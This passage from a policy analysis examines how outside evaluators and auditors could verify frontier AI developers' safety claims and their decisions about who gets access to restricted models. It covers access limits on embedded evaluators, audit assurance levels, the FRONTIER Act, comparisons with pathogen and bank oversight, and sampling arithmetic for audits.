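Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers were warning by early December that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

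Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate, and the terms would not differ for each evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

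Some of the developers' caution is reasonable. An embedded evaluator is an insider for security purposes, and a company that has found a recorder in its executive conference room has good reason to screen visitors who will work beside its unreleased models. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

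OpenAI can reject a Transluce researcher who has a security problem, but it could use the same power to reject one with a record of finding embarrassing things. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied, as they would with a refused applicant to Daybreak. Transluce can report which requests for information OpenAI declined, and a similar disclosure about rejected staff would help.

Redactions raise the same problem. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Two people said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published.

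Both companies disputed or qualified that description. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. If that right applies to Faculty's reports, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control.

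The right to disclose redactions is useful even when readers can't see the redacted evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusion and how much of its support was missing, though they could not judge whether the missing evidence supported it.

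Disclosure does not stop evaluators from being too gentle, which they have a reason to be if they need developers to invite them back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Their visit was planned for two days but grew to six after they noticed gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This is probably the best evidence for the critics, because it comes from the evaluators themselves.

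Transluce will send its complete findings, including any it cannot publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can take disputes there. A director who reads the full report can press for changes that the public would not know to ask for. This is considerably better than a private report to management, but it depends heavily on the independence of a board that shares most of its members with the company's own board.

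### What has changed since 2025?

In 2025 most outside review consisted of brief tests just before a model's release. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December, scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria included the use of external auditors. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Because the scores measured only what companies had written, even a high score would not have shown that an outsider had checked any decision.

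Through most of 2025, Anthropic's policy included a promise to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments. This is a useful precedent because such a review covers a company's conduct as well as its models, and could in principle extend to access decisions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies the same year. In its survey answers, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK institutes had tested early versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI kept the final say over what its own report on the model contained, and testers needed its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests.

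The terms have improved since then, though unevenly. METR (2026) stated in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose the company's redactions. By November, Apollo and Transluce had obtained the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

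Developers have made less progress on giving evaluators time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological skills, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In its principles for assessors, published in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems they find before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

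Transluce's second assessment, due in early 2027, comes closer to reviewing decisions than any other published plan. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results influence the decision to release a model. If it goes ahead as planned, an outsider will for the first time examine part of OpenAI's reasoning for releasing a model, though not how OpenAI chooses the model's users.

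## What would outside verification of access decisions require?

An outsider reviewing how a developer chooses the users of a restricted model would need the applicants' files and a standard to judge them by. Most people who have proposed outside review of frontier developers were thinking of dangerous models. Their plans would need extending before a reviewer could use them to judge whether Anthropic was right to turn the water utility down.

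### Proposals about access itself

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposed standards for judging the secret federal framework. One question is who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria. De Mooy describes the government's unexplained list of approved organisations as industrial policy without accountability, and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

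De Mooy's other standards mostly protect developers. A government review of a model would have a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different government authority. A utility that officials kept off the approved list would get none of these protections, but the same rules would work for applicants with little change. De Mooy accepts that some details should stay classified. Export rules have long handled this by publishing thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret.

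The independent body that Toh and Jain favour could be a national AI safety institute. Access to the most capable systems would depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards. If the institute applied these conditions itself, someone else would need to review its decisions.

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, want the government to publish a clear, risk-based framework for foreign employees' access. An auditor could then check access decisions against it. Feldman and colleagues address their eight measures to the president. Giving the government more responsibility changes who makes access decisions but does not establish who would verify them.

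### How much assurance is enough?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing developers. It proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, because an auditor who examines only the flagship product may miss riskier versions elsewhere, such as internal research models and preview builds for partners. Access decisions also matter most for those versions.

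They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, and mostly the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, decision records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
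| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. The top two levels might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

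AAL-1 would be nearly useless for access decisions, because the auditor would have to take the developer's word for how it made them. At AAL-2, an auditor could compare the written policy with what staff did in a sample of cases, but would still assume that the developer was not actively hiding anything. AAL-3 would add the right to look at any decision. Much of the extra work at AAL-4 goes into detecting secret training runs, which would not help an auditor find applications missing from the records. A useful audit of access decisions is therefore probably easier than an equally reliable audit of a model.

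Brundage and colleagues include misuse and information security among the risks that audits should cover, and both depend on who has access. An auditor could therefore check access decisions without changing the scheme, though somebody would have to write the tests. Some of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it.

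The kind of access an auditor gets also matters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's depth of access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that had reported the model's answer to a different input.

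The experiment has a plausible parallel in access decisions, though it did not involve them. An auditor with 200 short summaries could estimate how often a developer refuses small firms. But the auditor would need the original emails and timestamps, rather than more summaries, to notice that someone had rewritten a file after a complaint.

### What would the bills in Congress do?

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most developed audit scheme of any bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed it. The developer would pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation",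 which could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The summary lists no rule on choosing users. The framework must explain how a developer decides whether to deploy a model. Deploying includes making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving Mythos to a bank would probably count as deployment, and giving it to METR for testing would not. But a developer could explain why it deployed the model without explaining why it chose that bank.

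The bill would be fairly easy to extend to access decisions. If a developer wrote its access criteria into its framework, the annual auditor would have to check them. Few developers would do this voluntarily, since breaking the framework could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress or the Commerce official who sets the minimum requirements would probably have to mandate it.

The annual audit suits access decisions better than the licensed verifiers do, because the verifiers would test products, and a product test would not reveal that a developer had favoured its investors when granting access. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier idea, describes verification as "an independent crash test of the products themselves".

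The bill would also make unauthorised access to model weights a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's law. This rule would not cover the April breach, which is not known to have involved weights.

States might be unable to fill the gaps, because the bill as introduced would stop them from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected to a three-year ban because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

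LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may also need to say more about the office that would license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating that office in a single line of its definitions.

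The FRONTIER Act grew out of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page draft with its own section on audits by verification organisations. Its sponsors split up the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it, and the safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

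Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which was still a private draft in early November. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The article mentions safety plans, testing and incident reports, but not how developers choose their users.

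Both bills would do more to check the government than to check developers' choice of users. Under Anthropic's draft, officials could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first, but would have to state the reasons and defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. That would be a large improvement on the June directive. However, the FRONTIER Act's limits apply to orders about imminent catastrophic risk, and a future secretary might argue that they don't cover an export control because it serves a different purpose.

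Mandatory audits will probably need either President Trump's signature or a place in a larger bill that he cannot easily veto. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin considers an override hard to achieve at the current level of concern (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

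### Checks on pathogen laboratories and banks

Other industries already have outsiders who check access decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal examiners inside AI companies and cites the controls on dangerous pathogens and large banks as precedents. The proposal would keep the examiners out of "business decisions", so a developer could argue that they had no authority to review its choice of customers.

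The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may hold dozens of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory has to register, name an official responsible for compliance, and list everyone who needs access. The FBI checks each person for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction, and one of the two agencies then decides whether to grant access, which lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit the laboratory and can arrive unannounced. A laboratory director could not give a friend access to anthrax without the agency's approval, and an inspector could later compare the people using it with the approved list.

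The separation is incomplete because the agencies that grant approval also inspect, and both own laboratories that the programme covers. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The agencies have reduced the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. Inspections also miss problems. An Army laboratory in Utah sent out live anthrax by mistake for about a decade until a private company noticed in 2015.

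Banks choose their own customers, but US law requires them to verify who those customers are. A bank must have a written programme for this, a compliance officer and regular tests by people independent of the programme. Federal examiners then review the programme and the tests, and can read a sample of customer files. Since examiners do not approve customers, they can criticise an approval without criticising their own work. This system can still fail for years. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving 92% of its transactions by value unmonitored from 2018 to 2024.

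The pathogen programme covers a few hundred institutions at most, and the material stays in freezers that an inspector can visit, while an AI account can move to another country in seconds. The FBI mainly checks facts, such as whether an applicant has a conviction, but a developer has to judge whether the applicant needs the model and will use it well. Bank examiners apply rules developed over decades, whereas Anthropic changed its admission rules several times in 2026.

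A regulator may fine a bank heavily for accepting a money launderer, but a bank usually loses little by refusing an honest charity that works in a war zone, so many banks refuse whole groups of customers who look risky. If auditors of AI developers counted only bad admissions, developers would have the same reason to refuse small testing firms and applicants from poorer countries.

### An audit, step by step

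An auditor reviewing a year of one developer's decisions about access to a restricted model would start with the criteria. The developer would publish its minimum conditions and how it chooses between qualified applicants, but would show the auditor privately any warning signs that could help impostors if published. It would also keep old versions of the criteria, so that the auditor could judge each decision by the rules in force on the day it was made.

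Verification also requires a record of every grant and refusal. Each application gets a number when it arrives, before anyone knows the outcome. Its file contains the evidence, the names of the people who decided, their reasons, and any advice from partners or officials. Invitations need files too, because Anthropic chose most of the original Glasswing partners without a public application process. The auditor can test whether the record is complete by matching it against the accounts that can use the model. An account with no approval on file is a serious finding. Refusals create no account, so the auditor could invite refused applicants to submit their application receipts and check whether the developer has a file for each.

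The people who decide on access declare any conflicts of interest, such as when the applicant is an investor, large customer or competitor of the developer. The auditor also declares its own ties. If investors and large customers got access on weaker evidence than other applicants, the files should show it.

The auditor, rather than the developer, should draw a random sample of access decisions, including refusals, and be free to follow up anything odd. A developer can easily narrow an investigation. In the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. A second reviewer could decide some cases again without seeing the applicant's name or the original decision. Frequent disagreement between the two reviewers would suggest that the criteria are too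 vague to constrain anyone.

Granting a partner access also lets in people the developer never met, so the auditor picks some partners and compares their user lists with the teams they described in their applications. It also asks a few for proof of the background checks they promised. The developer's contracts would have to allow both checks. The same comparison should cover the developer's own contractors, since the April breach reportedly came through contractor access.

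Refused applicants get a reason and a deadline for appealing to someone who took no part in the first decision. The auditor checks how often appeals succeed. If half succeed, the first round of vetting is poor, but if none do, either the vetting is excellent or reviewers aren't really reconsidering the decisions.

Finally, the auditor publishes a summary with the number of applications, grants, refusals and successful appeals in each tier, the typical waiting time and the breaches found. De Mooy wants similar annual statistics on the government's reviews of models. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The auditor should also state in the public summary whether the developer refused to hand over any files.

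### How many files does the auditor need to read?

Suppose the developer made 200 decisions, 10 of which broke its criteria, and the auditor reads 30 files at random. The chance that all 10 bad decisions are among the 170 unread files is 170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191, or about 19%, so the auditor has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. Reading 60 files raises that chance to about 97%.

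| Bad decisions among 200 | Chance of finding at least one in 30 files | Chance of finding at least one in 60 files |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 2 | 28% | 51% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% |

An auditor who checks only a sample of access files is likely to notice habitual carelessness but miss a single corrupt favour. If the most dangerous tier has only a few dozen customers, the auditor should read every file in it and sample from the other tiers.

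A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 17 of the 200 decisions were bad, there would still be a slightly more than 5% chance that a sample of 30 included none of them. An auditor who found no bad decisions in that sample could therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18 of the 200 were bad. With a clean sample of 60, the auditor could say that fewer than nine were.

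These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a bad decision from the file. If the auditor recognised only half of the bad decisions, the 81% would fall to about 55%. A forged client reference may look genuine in the file, so the auditor should call some of the referees.

A larger sample would not reveal missing records. If 10 of 200 files were bad and someone deleted them before the auditor arrived, the auditor could read all of the remaining 190 and find nothing wrong. Matching files to accounts therefore matters at least as much as the size of the sample.

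If a developer correctly applied a rule that unfairly favours large organisations, the auditor would find no breaches. Readers might see the pattern in the public summary, but somebody would have to argue that the rule was wrong, and a regulator or legislature is better placed than an auditor to settle that.

### Objections to outside review

Delay would be a serious problem if an outsider had to approve every customer. A defender with an unpatched flaw may not be able to wait for approval. An audit afterwards avoids this delay but cannot undo an attack. A reasonable compromise would be to review most decisions afterwards and get a quick second opinion beforehand on the few that unlock the most dangerous capabilities.

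Cost is a weak objection to outside verification for the largest companies. Reviewing 60 files at half a day each would take one person 30 working days. Even a full AAL-2 audit, at $1 million or more, would cost little compared with Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation. A small developer would find it much harder to pay, which is a reason to limit the duty to large ones, as the FRONTIER Act does.

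**Secrecy** is harder to deal with. A list of everyone who has a restricted model would help attackers choose targets, and some refusals may rest on classified intelligence. The auditor has to see this material, but the public doesn't. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Officials could require security clearances for auditors who see intelligence. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account of the secret files, but that is better than trusting the decision-maker's.

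Too few auditors exist to test frontier models thoroughly. But an access audit mostly involves reading files, which bank examiners, background investigators and security auditors already know how to do. They would need a few experts in hacking or biology to judge whether an applicant's work required the model. Access audits could therefore grow faster than model evaluations without taking many researchers away from those evaluations.

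**Capture** is likely if developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. Even with these measures, auditors would still want to be hired again, so a regulator should occasionally repeat an auditor's work.

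Auditors who know which partners have weak security would be valuable targets for spies, especially if the same auditors visit several developers. Charnock and colleagues list precautions for model evaluators that would also work for these auditors, including reading rooms on the developer's premises, accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the job requires, and personnel screening. A separate body should do the screening, so that the developer cannot veto its own auditor.

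### Who should do the auditing?

A private auditor could start soonest, because a developer could sign a contract without waiting for Congress. But the auditor would depend on that contract for payment and access, and could not force a partner to open its records or a developer to reverse a decision. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Brundage's organisation, wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Such a law would at least stop companies from opting out.

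A regulator could demand records and impose penalties. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors into AI companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Those auditors would test products, so the proposal would need to be extended to cover access decisions. Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, proposed a framework in October that would require developers to give auditors the access they need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. OpenAI prefers a weaker regulator. Its June blueprint would have CAISI evaluate models and recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

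The main problem with having a regulator verify access decisions is that the government now helps make some of them, so an auditor from the Commerce Department could have the same conflict of interest as CAISI.

A mixed body would combine private auditors with public supervision. Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's version, in which competing verifiers hold licences that the government can revoke if their work proves unreliable. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but it could also reward leniency, because developers would choose which verifier to use. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", like the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies.

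The mixed model looks best for developers' decisions, provided that whoever licenses the auditors has no part in choosing partners. The FRONTIER Act does not meet this condition because it puts licensing in the Commerce Department. Congress could fix this by moving licensing to an independent agency.

The government's own decisions need a different reviewer. De Mooy suggests requiring that an inspector general (a department's internal watchdog) or Congress be notified when officials fail to report on their reviews. Inspectors general can examine classified files, but the president can remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. GAO answers to Congress and already audits classified programmes. It could start with the more than 100 organisations that Lutnick approved in June and ask which others the department considered but left out.
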